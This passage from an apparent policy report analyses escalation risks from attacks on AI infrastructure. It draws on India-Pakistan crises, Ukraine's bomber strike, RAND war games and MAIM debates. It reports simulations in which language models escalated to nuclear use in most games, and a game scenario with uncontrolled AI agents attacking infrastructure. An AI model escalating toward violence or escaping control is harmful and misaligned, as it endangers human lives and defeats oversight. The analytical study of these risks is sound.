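Kosygin's assurances made Chinese leaders more suspicious, even though he was offering to negotiate. If Washington struck Chinese data centres and then promised that the attack was over, it would have to overcome at least as much distrust. But China in 1969 was in the middle of the Cultural Revolution, a decade of political upheaval, and had very little experience with nuclear weapons. Its present leaders might interpret a similar message more calmly, and they could check it using satellites and radars.

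### India and Pakistan in 2019

On 14 February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police in Indian-administered Kashmir. Jaish-e-Mohammed, a Pakistan-based militant group, claimed responsibility. On 26 February Indian aircraft bombed what India called a training camp near Balakot. It was the first Indian air strike beyond the disputed territory of Kashmir since the 1971 war. India called the strike preemptive because it expected more attacks by the militants, and non-military because it had not targeted Pakistan's armed forces.

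Pakistan retaliated the next day. Its aircraft dropped bombs near Indian military positions in Kashmir, and Pakistan said the misses were deliberate. In the air battle that followed, Pakistan shot down an Indian fighter and captured the pilot. Indian air defences also shot down one of India's own helicopters by mistake, killing everyone aboard. Pakistan returned the pilot on 1 March, and the crisis subsided.

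The lack of damage probably helped limit escalation. India claimed to have killed many militants, but commercial satellite photographs showed the main buildings still standing. Each government could tell its public it had succeeded, and neither had lost anything it needed to recover by force.

How near the crisis came to nuclear use is disputed. Mike Pompeo, then the American secretary of state, later wrote that his Indian counterpart had told him Pakistan was preparing nuclear weapons for a strike. Pakistan rejected this account, and nobody has published evidence that would settle the matter. But if an Indian minister did believe Pakistan was preparing a nuclear strike, that belief could have started a spiral of escalation.

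Three years later, in March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile that landed more than 100 kilometres inside Pakistan. The Pakistani air force tracked it, and Pakistan protested but did not retaliate. A single missile fired outside a crisis is easy to take for a mistake, so the incident is weak evidence of how a government would interpret a salvo.

### Four days in May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 civilians near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. Over the next two weeks India suspended a river-water treaty, the two countries closed their main land crossing, and soldiers exchanged fire along the line that divides Kashmir. The strikes that followed began during a crisis rather than in ordinary peacetime.

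Shortly after one in the morning on 7 May, India attacked nine sites that it said militants used. Some were in Pakistan's Punjab province, well outside Kashmir. India called the attack measured and non-escalatory, and stressed that it hit no military facilities. Pakistan reported civilian deaths and said it had shot down five Indian aircraft. India later admitted losing some but did not say how many. Pakistani artillery killed civilians on the Indian side of the Line of Control.

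On 8 May, India said Pakistan had tried overnight to hit military sites in northern and western India with drones and missiles. Pakistan denied this. India then attacked air-defence radars in Pakistan and said it had disabled a system at Lahore. Pakistan reported shooting down more than two dozen Indian drones.

On 9 May, India said that Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 drones over 36 places overnight. Pakistan denied this too. Shelling continued, and American officials, who had at first stayed out of the conflict, began pressing both governments to stop.

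Before dawn on 10 May, India fired missiles at Pakistani air bases, including Nur Khan, in the garrison city of Rawalpindi. It later said it had struck eleven bases. Pakistan fired missiles and drones at air bases and other military sites in India. Each government said it was responding to the other's attack. That afternoon their directors-general of military operations spoke by telephone, and a ceasefire took effect at 5 p.m. Indian time. Both sides reported violations that evening, but the ceasefire held.

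India went from avoiding Pakistan's armed forces to bombing air bases across the country in a little over three days. At a seminar that June, an Indian naval attaché said India had lost aircraft on the first night because political leaders had forbidden attacks on Pakistan's military sites and air defences. He said the armed forces then changed tactics and suppressed the defences first. The Indian embassy said the press had taken his remarks out of context. If he was right, India faced the offensive pressure that Posen described, because military losses made it hard for civilian leaders to maintain the limits they had set. A government that lost aircraft over defended data centres could come under the same pressure.

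### Nur Khan and the nuclear signals

Nur Khan is mainly a base for transport and refuelling aircraft, so India had a conventional reason to attack it. It is also near the headquarters of the Strategic Plans Division, which manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. Pakistani leaders could have wondered whether India was warning them that it could destroy their nuclear command. No public evidence shows that India intended such a warning or that the attack damaged nuclear command and control.

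The missiles' payload was ambiguous. In July 2025 Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, said the armed forces had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether a BrahMos cruise missile heading for Nur Khan carried a nuclear warhead. India describes the BrahMos as a conventional weapon. Sanaullah is a politician, and he was praising American mediation at the time, so his figure is not reliable evidence of how Pakistan's warning system worked. But his statement shows that a senior official was willing to describe the attack as a possible case of misinterpreted warning.

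On the morning of 10 May, Pakistan's military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons. The defence minister then said no meeting had taken place and none was scheduled. The first announcement may have been a nuclear signal to India, an attempt to alarm Washington into intervening, or a routine step that officials described badly. Rumours spread online that India had hit a nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills. India denied attacking the site, and the International Atomic Energy Agency said it knew of no radiation leak in Pakistan.

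Pakistan's most senior general said at the end of May that neither side had moved towards using nuclear weapons. India's foreign secretary reportedly told members of parliament that the fighting had stayed conventional and that Pakistan had sent no nuclear signals. President Trump has repeatedly claimed that he prevented a nuclear war. All three had reasons for their versions, since Pakistan wanted to look responsible, India wanted to show that nuclear threats had not restrained it, and Trump wanted credit for the ceasefire.

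The first part of a classical mechanism therefore appeared within four days, when a conventional campaign reached a site close to nuclear command, possibly for purely conventional reasons. There is no public evidence of the later part, in which leaders fear for their arsenal and prepare to use it. The ceasefire came about fourteen hours after the attack on Nur Khan, so we do not know what Pakistan would have done if the attacks on its bases had continued for another week.

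Each Indian attack was also larger than the last. India bombed one site in 2019 and nine on the first night in 2025. On 12 May Prime Minister Narendra Modi said India would answer any future terrorist attack and would not tolerate "nuclear blackmail". He seems to have concluded from the crisis that India could strike again.

### Russia's bombers

Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers on 1 June 2025 did far more direct damage to nuclear forces. Ukrainian agents smuggled drones into Russia in trucks and launched 117 of them near several air bases, including one in eastern Siberia. Ukraine said it hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that it hit up to 20 and destroyed about ten. Russia acknowledged damage but said it would repair the aircraft.

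The bombers can carry nuclear weapons, but Russia had been using them to fire conventional cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities, which gave Ukraine an obvious conventional reason to attack them. Russia's published nuclear doctrine says Russia may consider using nuclear weapons if an enemy attack on important state or military sites undermines its ability to retaliate with nuclear forces. Russia did not treat the drone attack as meeting that condition. It responded a few days later with a large conventional missile and drone attack on Ukraine.

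Ukraine's drone attack on Russia's nuclear-capable bombers is good evidence that a nuclear power can lose some of its nuclear-capable forces to a conventional attack without responding with nuclear weapons. It is weaker evidence against Posen's theory, which concerns losses that threaten a state's ability to retaliate. Most of Russia's long-range nuclear warheads are on land-based missiles and submarines, which the drones did not hit. Ukraine also has no nuclear weapons, so Russian leaders had no reason to fear a Ukrainian nuclear attack.

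The war also made the attack easier to interpret, because after more than three years of fighting, Russian leaders knew who had sent the drones and why.

### Three crises without nuclear use

The two Indian campaigns and the Ukrainian attack did not lead to nuclear use. Three cases can rule out the idea that such attacks almost always lead to nuclear use, but they cannot show that the risk is low. If each attack had carried a one in ten chance of nuclear use, the chance of getting through all three without it would still have been 0.9³, or about 73 per cent. With a one in five chance each time, it would have been about 51 per cent.

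None of the three was a preventive attack on a great power's economy or technology. India said it was punishing militants and preventing further attacks by them, and Pakistan could accept a ceasefire without giving up anything it needed for its future. China could not accept a ceasefire on those terms if the United States insisted that it remain behind in AI. The plans of 1964 and the Soviet threats of 1969 were closer in purpose to a strike on AI infrastructure, but nobody carried them out, so we do not know how China would have responded.

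India and Pakistan had also fought several wars and many smaller battles. Their officers regularly used a hotline, and both governments remembered how the 2019 crisis had ended. The United States, which was stronger than either, could press both to stop. Washington and Beijing lack that recent experience, and no stronger state could press them to stop.

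## What war games and simulations show

War games let researchers watch people respond to an attack that has never happened. The players take the roles of leaders, a facilitator describes an invented crisis, and researchers record what the players recommend and why. Researchers can repeat the game with new players, which they can't do with a real crisis. But the players' decisions have no real consequences, and the players know only what the designers tell them.

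### Would players attack a rival's AI programme?

RAND's game Breakwater deals most directly with this question. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) says the game's designers want to learn when competitors would use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival, how beliefs about the pace of AI affect the risks they accept, and what makes the race more or less stable. RAND presents its findings from early plays as initial observations and hypotheses, which can suggest what to test next but are not estimates of how often a government would attack.

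Players in another RAND game, Cyber Surprise, were quick to recommend sabotage. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article about RAND's results, describes six sessions from 2025. Analysts, outside experts and some former senior officials played the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the American president in emergencies. The crisis begins when US intelligence learns that China has an AI system that can find and repair weaknesses in software. American hackers start losing access to Chinese networks. Over the next week, cyberattacks hit American banks, manufacturers and telecommunications companies, and also disrupt Taiwan as a typhoon approaches. The evidence points to Beijing, though not conclusively.

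Many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or exploit the remaining access before it disappeared, and some suggested stealing the model. Several described the choice as "use-it-or-lose-it". Their reasoning resembles the logic of Acton's damage-limitation window, except that they feared losing access to computer networks rather than the sensors needed to fight a nuclear war. Such pressure can therefore arise before a war, at least among players. But the designers wrote the vanishing access into the scenario, so it isn't surprising that players talked about using it. The players also had little reliable information about what the Chinese system could do, and Debs and Monteiro's model predicts mistaken attacks under similar uncertainty.

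*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a related pattern in Two Moonshots, a game from the same series. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response. This fits Burdette and Demelash's argument about which beliefs make an attack more likely. However, players who already favoured confrontation may have been more inclined to believe there was such an advantage.

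### How players responded to an attack

In RAND's Robot Insurgency game, the United States is the victim. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports on four two-hour runs with about 50 players in all. Roughly a third were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. The players again acted as the Principals Committee.

The game begins after a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The players don't know who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading through networks around the world.

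The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. They said a Chinese attack would be an act of war and wanted an assertive response to stop China from acting elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. They might need a broad coalition that included China to respond to terrorists. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks. They recognised that the United States could hardly mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time.

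The second turn shows that a wrong guess could have been dangerous. If the president had blamed China in the first week, American forces might have mobilised around Taiwan in response to an attack that China had not made. Beijing, knowing it was innocent, might have thought the United States was preparing to attack. This would be inadvertent escalation in RAND's broad sense, even without damage to any nuclear weapon or warning radar. Players also leaned towards more aggressive responses when they were unsure whether more attacks were coming.

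The Republic of Agora (2025) describes mock cabinet meetings about a deadly cyberattack on the United States, where every debate centered on whether the country was at war. The less certain players were that a government was responsible, the more slowly and tentatively they responded. In the game about Russia, some players were willing to begin retaliating even though one private security firm blamed the Russian government, another blamed activist hackers, and the National Security Agency had not reached a conclusion.

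A missile attack would leave much less doubt about who was responsible, so leaders would have one less reason to wait. But covert physical attacks could be as confusing as cyberattacks. Between June 2025 and April 2026, RAND ran seven games in which China exploits American anger about AI and job losses, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. According to RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on these games, players struggled to tell protest, foreign influence and sabotage apart in time to respond, and found that the usual diplomatic, economic and cyber responses might not be enough.

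These RAND games are better at revealing how players reason than at predicting what a government would do. Smith and colleagues based their results on notes of the discussions and made small changes to the scenario between runs. All the players in Robot Insurgency and Cyber Surprise took American roles, so nobody had to decide how Beijing would react. Rich Girven of RAND, who counts 52 runs of nine scenarios in the wider series, describes the goal as preparedness rather than prediction.

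### Schneider's games and the surveys on retaliation

Jacquelyn Schneider directs the war-gaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. According to *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, she has run games on AI and crisis escalation for several years, in which participants play the nations on both sides.

An earlier game that she ran with Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer was closer to an experiment. Its 580 players faced a crisis between nuclear-armed states. The researchers varied whether a team could use a cyber weapon against the enemy's nuclear command and control, and whether its own system was vulnerable to one. They published the results in 2023.

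Teams that feared for their own nuclear command and control showed no immediate inclination to use nuclear weapons first. This counts against the simplest version of crisis instability, in which a frightened government uses its nuclear weapons at once. Teams that were overconfident in their own cyber weapon posed the greater danger, because they planned more aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces. This suggests that an attacker that has spent months inside a rival's networks preparing a strike could become too confident about what it can do next. Vulnerable teams were more inclined to delegate launch authority in advance or to automate launches. A country that had just lost its data centres might consider the same precautions, which would make accidental nuclear use more likely.

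Surveys can isolate the effect of a weapon more cheaply than games can, and Kreps and Schneider used one to do this with Americans. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and two colleagues then showed 1,848 people in the United States, Britain and Israel television news reports of invented attacks, some of them cyberattacks on infrastructure and others conventional attacks. Among the cyberattacks, only lethal ones produced strong support for military retaliation, and anger explained the effect better than fear did.

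So the firebreak between cyber and physical force may depend heavily on whether anyone dies. The players in Robot Insurgency called a Chinese cyberattack an act of war after being told of 26 deaths. Sabotage that only ruined a training run would probably provoke less public anger. But neither survey asked about AI programmes or included Chinese respondents. A government that feared falling permanently behind might also care more about the lost system than about casualties.

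### Simulations played by language models

Some researchers have replaced the players with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. In early 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London published a study in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google played against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Each turn, a model reflected on the situation, forecast its opponent's move, and then acted. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, meant for battlefield use, in about 95 per cent of the games. Payne called the results "sobering", according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*.

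The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence research institute in London, has described simulations in which nuclear first use tended to occur when one side seemed about to lose the conventional war in a particular region.

If leaders behaved like this, most of the nuclear risk from a strike on data centres would come from the war that followed. On the first day, the target has lost some buildings and chips, but its armed forces are intact and neither side is close to defeat. Several weeks later, one side might have lost much of its fleet or be unable to hold Taiwan, and its leaders might consider using nuclear weapons to avoid losing. Preventing retaliation from growing into a general war would therefore remove most of the danger. The earlier worked example, which used illustrative numbers, also suggested this.

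The RUSI pattern provides little evidence about the risk that the target misreads the first missiles, because a model works from a written account of events, while a warning crew has to interpret a few radar tracks in minutes. The pattern concerns military defeat, but a government might react similarly to what it saw as permanent defeat in the AI race.

There are stronger reasons not to treat the models as stand-ins for leaders. Their training data include much writing on nuclear strategy, and strategists have long expected a state that is losing a conventional war to consider nuclear use. A model that considers nuclear use when it is losing may only be repeating them. The same three models also played all 21 of Payne's games, so the games are not equivalent to the decisions of 21 governments. If one model had an unusual tendency to escalate, more games would only measure that tendency more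 precisely.

Results also vary with the set-up. War on the Rocks describes another simulation, in which two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, face a military crisis over a long-running border dispute. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When the designers then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the two sides again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Players chose their own aims in both versions. If a designer instead orders one side to win the dispute, that order supplies part of the motive for escalation.

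Max Lamparth, Schneider and colleagues had both 214 national security experts and language models play the same crisis between the United States and China. The two groups' choices were broadly similar, but the models could be more aggressive and responded strongly to changes in the scenario. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. In a real government, it matters who takes part in the decision, as the reported disagreement between Grechko and Ogarkov in 1969 suggests.

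### Testing the difference between peace and war

None of these games varies only whether the two states begin at peace or at war. A 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, in which language models played eight invented countries, comes fairly close. Some runs began with no conflict, some after an invasion and others after a cyberattack. The models tended to escalate even without an initial conflict. But the opening event changed along with the starting condition, so the study cannot show how the same attack would look in peace and in war.

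Other games begin in a crisis or a war. In CSIS's *Red Kraken*, members of the US House of Representatives played the US government in a Taiwan crisis against an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and records of Chinese cyber operations. RAND's *Inverted Rook* (2026) involves attacks on American infrastructure while the country fights abroad. *Designing A Strange Game* (Worman, Frelinger and colleagues, 2023) describes a game about deterring nuclear use during a war. We can't simply compare these games with Robot Insurgency, because they differ in their players, weapons and decisions as well as in how they begin.

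A direct test would keep all of those the same. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* offers a model, since its 2023 crisis games varied what players knew about a rival's AI. In a test comparing peace and war, each team would lead a nuclear-armed state, and researchers would randomly assign each team to one of five situations.

| Situation before the attack | What the new attack destroys | Why include it |
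|---|---|---|
| Peace | Three data centres | The opening strike |
| Two weeks of conventional war | Three data centres | The effect of already being at war |
| Peace | Three data centres and a nuclear warning radar | The effect of damage to nuclear warning |
| Two weeks of conventional war | Three data centres and a nuclear warning radar | Whether that damage matters more in wartime |
| Two weeks of conventional war | Nothing | How far teams would escalate anyway |

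In the wartime versions, the teams should already have lost ships and aircraft but no nuclear forces or sensors. Otherwise, researchers could not tell whether a team was reacting to the war or to the weakening of its nuclear deterrent.

After the attack, each team would estimate how likely it was that another attack was coming and that the attacker wanted to disarm them. Researchers would then record whether the team struck the attacker's homeland, dispersed its missiles, fitted warheads or delegated launch authority. Counting all retaliation would be misleading, because the wartime teams would be fighting anyway. If the classical mechanisms matter most, losing the radar should change the teams' behaviour more than whether they started at peace or at war. If crossing the war threshold is dangerous in itself, the teams at peace should become much more suspicious of the attacker's aims, even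 with their radars intact.

The test would need many players. If 20 per cent of teams put nuclear forces on alert in one condition and 40 per cent did in another, researchers would need about 80 teams in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. With five players on each team, that comparison alone would take 800 people, more than Schneider's 580. If the chance of nuclear use rose from 1 to 2 per cent, they would need more than 2,000 teams in each condition. A game of realistic size could therefore measure suspicion and nuclear alerts much better than nuclear use. Researchers would also need to include Chinese players before they could apply the results to Beijing with much confidence.

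## Proposals to keep a strike from becoming a war

Nobody has run such a test, so governments would have to choose safeguards against escalation without its results. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that introduced MAIM, proposes that rival states settle in advance how sabotage would escalate and how to make it less destructive. Several critics of MAIM would rather make attacks on AI programmes less attractive.

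### The rungs of MAIM's ladder

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) arranges attacks on a rival's AI project as an escalation ladder. The table lists the paper's examples and adds what the target would probably notice.

| Rung | Examples | What the target would probably notice |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, hacking their phones | Often nothing |
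| Covert sabotage | Stealing a model, degrading a training run, making chips fail more often | Faults that could pass for ordinary failures |
| Overt cyberattack | Deleting code, attacking data centres or power plants through their computers | An attack, though perhaps not who made it |
| Kinetic attack | Destroying data centres or their power plants | An attack on its territory, usually by a known state |
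| Broader hostilities | Attacking many data centres, threatening targets unrelated to AI | The start of a war |

Most governments would probably place the threshold for war between the cyberattacks and the kinetic attacks. The next threshold, between bombing data centres and bombing many data centres, is much vaguer because nobody has said how many count as "many". Schelling thought that opponents have trouble recognising limits of degree like this one.

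The overt cyberattack rung also covers attacks of very different severity. Deleting code would hurt a company, while shutting down a power plant might cut power to a hospital. The surveys on retaliation suggest that the public reacts much more strongly once a cyberattack has killed people, so two attacks on the same rung could provoke very different responses.

### Announcing the rungs in advance

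Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage the other to be common knowledge, so that the victim of a cyberattack does not mistake it for something larger. This would partly substitute for the limits that earlier fighting would have set, and might ease the victim's fear that the attacker's aims are unlimited. If Washington had said for years that it would disrupt any Chinese project in which AI systems did all the research, Beijing would have less reason to see a ruined training run as preparation for war.

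But the ladder covers only the attacker's moves, and whether a war follows depends largely on the target's reply. A target has good reason not to promise a mild reply, because such a promise would invite an attack. Delaney lists a credible commitment to severe retaliation among the options for Americans who would rather race than accept MAIM. If Beijing announced its ladder and Washington announced severe retaliation, both governments would find it harder to back down.

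An attack on the covert rungs also can't both pass for an accident and serve as a warning, since a rival that blames a software fault has received no message. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable even without bugs, which helps to hide sabotage. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that early attacks can themselves signal to a rival that it has crossed a line. A government that had heard its rival threaten sabotage might also blame the rival when one of its own training runs failed by accident.

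Announcements could plausibly work on the lower rungs of the escalation ladder, such as spying and hacking, because states have long experience of doing both to one another. They have no such experience with missile strikes on a nuclear power's data centres. A government could announce that it regarded such strikes as a limited step, but it would learn whether its rival agreed only after the first one.

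### Cyberattacks first, and data centres far from cities

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to get better at cyberattacks on AI projects, such as corrupting training data or disrupting the software that handles faulty chips, so that they can avoid kinetic attacks. The proposal relies on the firebreak between cyber and physical force. States have more peacetime experience with cyberattacks than with any other rung of the escalation ladder above espionage, but little of that experience involves a programme that a government considers vital to its survival.

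They also propose building large data centres in remote places, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that an attack would not endanger cities. Fewer deaths would mean less public pressure to retaliate. Delaney adds that the sites should be separate from critical military and civilian infrastructure, which would also reduce entanglement. A government can do this alone, and its rival can check much of it by satellite, so the measure does not depend on trust or on earlier fighting.

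But distance from cities is not enough. If a remote site were close to missile silos, as in the earlier Gansu example, the defender would be more likely to misinterpret warning of a strike. An attacker who would not bomb a building in the middle of Shanghai might also be more willing to strike a remote site because expected casualties are low.

### Inspections and undefended data centres

Inspections are meant to keep a government from attacking on inconclusive evidence, which can happen in Debs and Monteiro's model. Under MAIM, states would use the threat of sabotage to demand access to each other's sites. Inspectors could then distinguish a project to build a dangerous system from a data centre that only runs consumer services. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which states allowed unarmed observation flights over their territory.

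Another proposal is to have an AI system inspect the code and commands at a site and report only whether the developers are complying, without revealing secrets. Its proponents call the idea speculative. Each government would have to trust that the other had not tampered with the inspecting system.

Both sides can test inspections in peacetime and correct mistakes before a crisis, which they cannot do with announced rungs. But inspections show a state's current activities and cannot settle a preventive attacker's worries about what it will do later. Israel bombed Osirak even though international inspectors monitored the reactor. Inspections would do more to prevent attacks based on false alarms than attacks by a government that distrusts its rival's future intentions.

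The most contentious measure is an understanding that nobody will fortify large data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues take the idea from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences so that each superpower stayed vulnerable to the other. They estimate that an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one. A rival would have several extra years to attack before the site was out of reach, and the understanding would remove the pressure to do so.

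Satellites should be able to detect a very large excavation, so the rule may be fairly easy to monitor. Its drawback is that each government must leave a valuable industry exposed to its main rival. The data centres would also be exposed to everyone else, and the attacks in the Gulf showed that cheap drones can be enough to damage one.

### Does MAIM create the danger?

RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) responded to the proposal within weeks in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They doubted that the threat was credible because, as Mazarr later summarised in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, neither country can hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and intelligence about AI progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. They also doubted that the threat would deter anyone, because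 a state that gives up its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the tension comes from building superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. Poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would push rivals towards early or mistaken attacks in any such race. They think a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' systems. In their view, MAIM would give these pressures some structure. A rival that kept racing under MAIM would still have to spend heavily on protection, and might avoid the riskiest methods.

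The reply is right that the fear does not depend on the doctrine. Burdette and Demelash found reasons for preventive attack without assuming that any state had adopted MAIM. This shows that MAIM is not the only source of danger, but it does not show that MAIM reduces the danger. A doctrine can still change how governments act on the fear. A state that had prepared its sabotage and publicly promised to use it could respond to a false alarm more quickly, and would find it more embarrassing to wait.

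The two sides also disagree about who would be the aggressor. Rehman and colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that seeking total dominance is coercive too, and that other states could consider it an act of war. If governments adopted that view, the attacker would believe it was defending itself and the victim would believe it had been attacked in peacetime, so each would expect the other to back down.

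### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, dispute the analogy with mutual assured destruction. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence effective:

- a clear red line
- an attack that the victim can see coming
- an attacker that the victim can identify
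- forces that survive to retaliate
- retaliation that is very likely to succeed
- weapons that are hard to lose control of
- a shared understanding of all this

They think MAIM lacks the first three and the last, and that the others are doubtful. They also argue that the threat of retaliation could deter the saboteur. China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that the comparison was only a teaching device. Under MAIM, states would sabotage a project when they saw it as an imminent threat, so MAIM does not require retaliation. The victim would not need to identify the saboteur either, because the risk of sabotage by anyone could discourage a project. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But they were writing in September 2025, after Iran had responded to the United States with restraint and five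 months before the wider war began.

Their answer deals with the logical objection but makes the escalation problem harder. Mazarr argues that nuclear deterrence rested on each side's ability to retaliate after a first strike, and that MAIM reverses this by making first strikes a standing policy. Nuclear deterrence succeeds when nobody attacks, but under MAIM states might have to carry out sabotage repeatedly to keep the threat believable, and the victim could misread any of these attacks. Sabotage may deter a project even if the saboteur is never identified, but a frightened victim may then blame the wrong country.

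Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully automated AI research as a red line. David Abecassis objects that such research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could respond. They answer that, according to most projections, this would take months to years. Delaney notes that automation increases gradually, so a state could approach the line in steps too small to provoke a response.

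Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that vague threats can work, since no rival has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. But rivals may have had other reasons to hold back. Vague threats also don't help prevent inadvertent escalation, because a government may not realise it is about to cross a line.

### Delaney's three premises

Delaney separates the argument into premises and gives his confidence in each, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur.

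| Premise | For | Against | His confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence | AI that improves itself could turn a small lead into a huge one | Even superintelligence may not overcome nuclear deterrence | About 70% |
| If so, China delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage | China would not trust the United States to respect its sovereignty | China may fear retaliation, or expect to catch up | About 60% |
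| If so, the United States backs down | Americans care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance | Hawks may prevail, or development may continue underground | About 60% |

Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM accurately describes events. The same figures imply a 17 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China sabotages American AI and the United States does not back down, or about two dangerous failures for every three successes. Many of those failures would fall short of war, because the second premise includes cyberattacks. The estimates are one researcher's judgement.

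Delaney also thinks attacks on American AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan. The taboo on attacking another country's data centres in peacetime may therefore be one of the stronger safeguards available. MAIM's supporters want to weaken this taboo, since they hope norms will become more accepting of sabotage.

### Restraint and resilience

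Mazarr prefers an approach he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI progress. The United States would also improve its intelligence on AI, keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind, and make its society and its AI industry harder to disable. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so no single moment would make a strike look decisive.

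Promises would help least when leaders were most afraid, because of the commitment problem. Mazarr accepts that there is too little trust for promises to be enough. Resilience, through backups and dispersed computing, requires less trust. In the earlier example, a strike with a 0.5 chance of success made sense if the chance of war was below 0.2. If resilience cut the chance of success to 0.1, a strike would make sense only if the chance of war was below 0.04. A victim that had kept most of its computing would also be under less pressure to retaliate at once.

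Building new defences is risky because a rival might attack before they were ready, which is the main reason MAIM's supporters oppose fortification. Mazarr's measures also include hiding parts of the AI industry, even though each government would be trying to learn more about the other's. If the hiding worked, each would know less about its rival's industry, and mistaken attacks would become more likely. Spare capacity and off-site copies seem safer than secret bunkers, because a government can show them to its rival without making them much less useful.

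The strategy that Frelinger and Mueller call AGI Rideout depends less on Beijing's promises. The United States would make its AI industry resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it, so that coming second need not mean lasting defeat. However, American leaders might struggle to feel confident about surviving a rival's AGI before they knew what it could do.

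*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) favours international cooperation, perhaps supported by "carefully crafted deterrence measures". It argues that a country should not treat it as certain that its opponents will race, because it can influence whether they do.

### What an attacker could say

If the safeguards failed and the United States fired missiles at three Chinese data centres, Washington would want Beijing to know that they carried no nuclear warheads. It could send a message saying so ten minutes before impact and name the buildings, which would reduce the risk of misinterpreted warning and give night staff some time to leave. Iran gave a warning before it fired at Al Udeid in 2025, but it seems to have wanted to do little damage. An attacker that needed to destroy its targets might give no warning for fear of alerting the air defences.

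Chinese leaders could not verify the message in ten minutes. If the missiles then hit exactly the buildings Washington had named, the leaders would have one reason to take its next message seriously.

That message would presumably be that the attack was over, but a government planning a second attack would send the same message. In the earlier example, Chinese leaders put the chance that the United States wanted to disarm them at 10 per cent after the strike. The message should not change that estimate, because the United States would send it whether or not it wanted to disarm them.

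Actions could be more persuasive than words. The United States could, for example, move its bombers and aircraft carriers away from Asia. If China thought that a government with limited aims would do this 80 per cent of the time, and one planning a disarming attack only 10 per cent of the time, seeing the withdrawal would lower its estimate of the chance of a disarming attack from 10 per cent to about 1.4 per cent. But the withdrawal would leave American bases in the region less protected just when China might retaliate, so commanders would probably oppose it.

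Chinese leaders would hear Washington's reassurance alongside its other messages. It might warn China not to rebuild or retaliate, and the president might boast of the attack to voters. In 1969, Chinese leaders doubted that Soviet Premier Kosygin spoke for his government, so they would be more likely to believe a reassurance that came from the president and that American officers and diplomats then repeated without variation.

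### The US-China channel for AI incidents

The United States and China have begun work on a communication channel for AI. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed it to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026, leaving chip export controls aside. After a summit between Trump and Xi that week, the White House announced a channel for "SI incidents" and a dialogue on risks and benefits. "SI" stands for super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while China's State Council wrote "AI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, and neither defines an incident in the sentences on the channel.

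The channel was still unfinished in November. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the countries were setting it up so that either could promptly warn the other of serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Two days later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described a proposed channel for serious incidents involving each country's own models. The dialogue's next exchange was due in November, but whether it took place is unclear.

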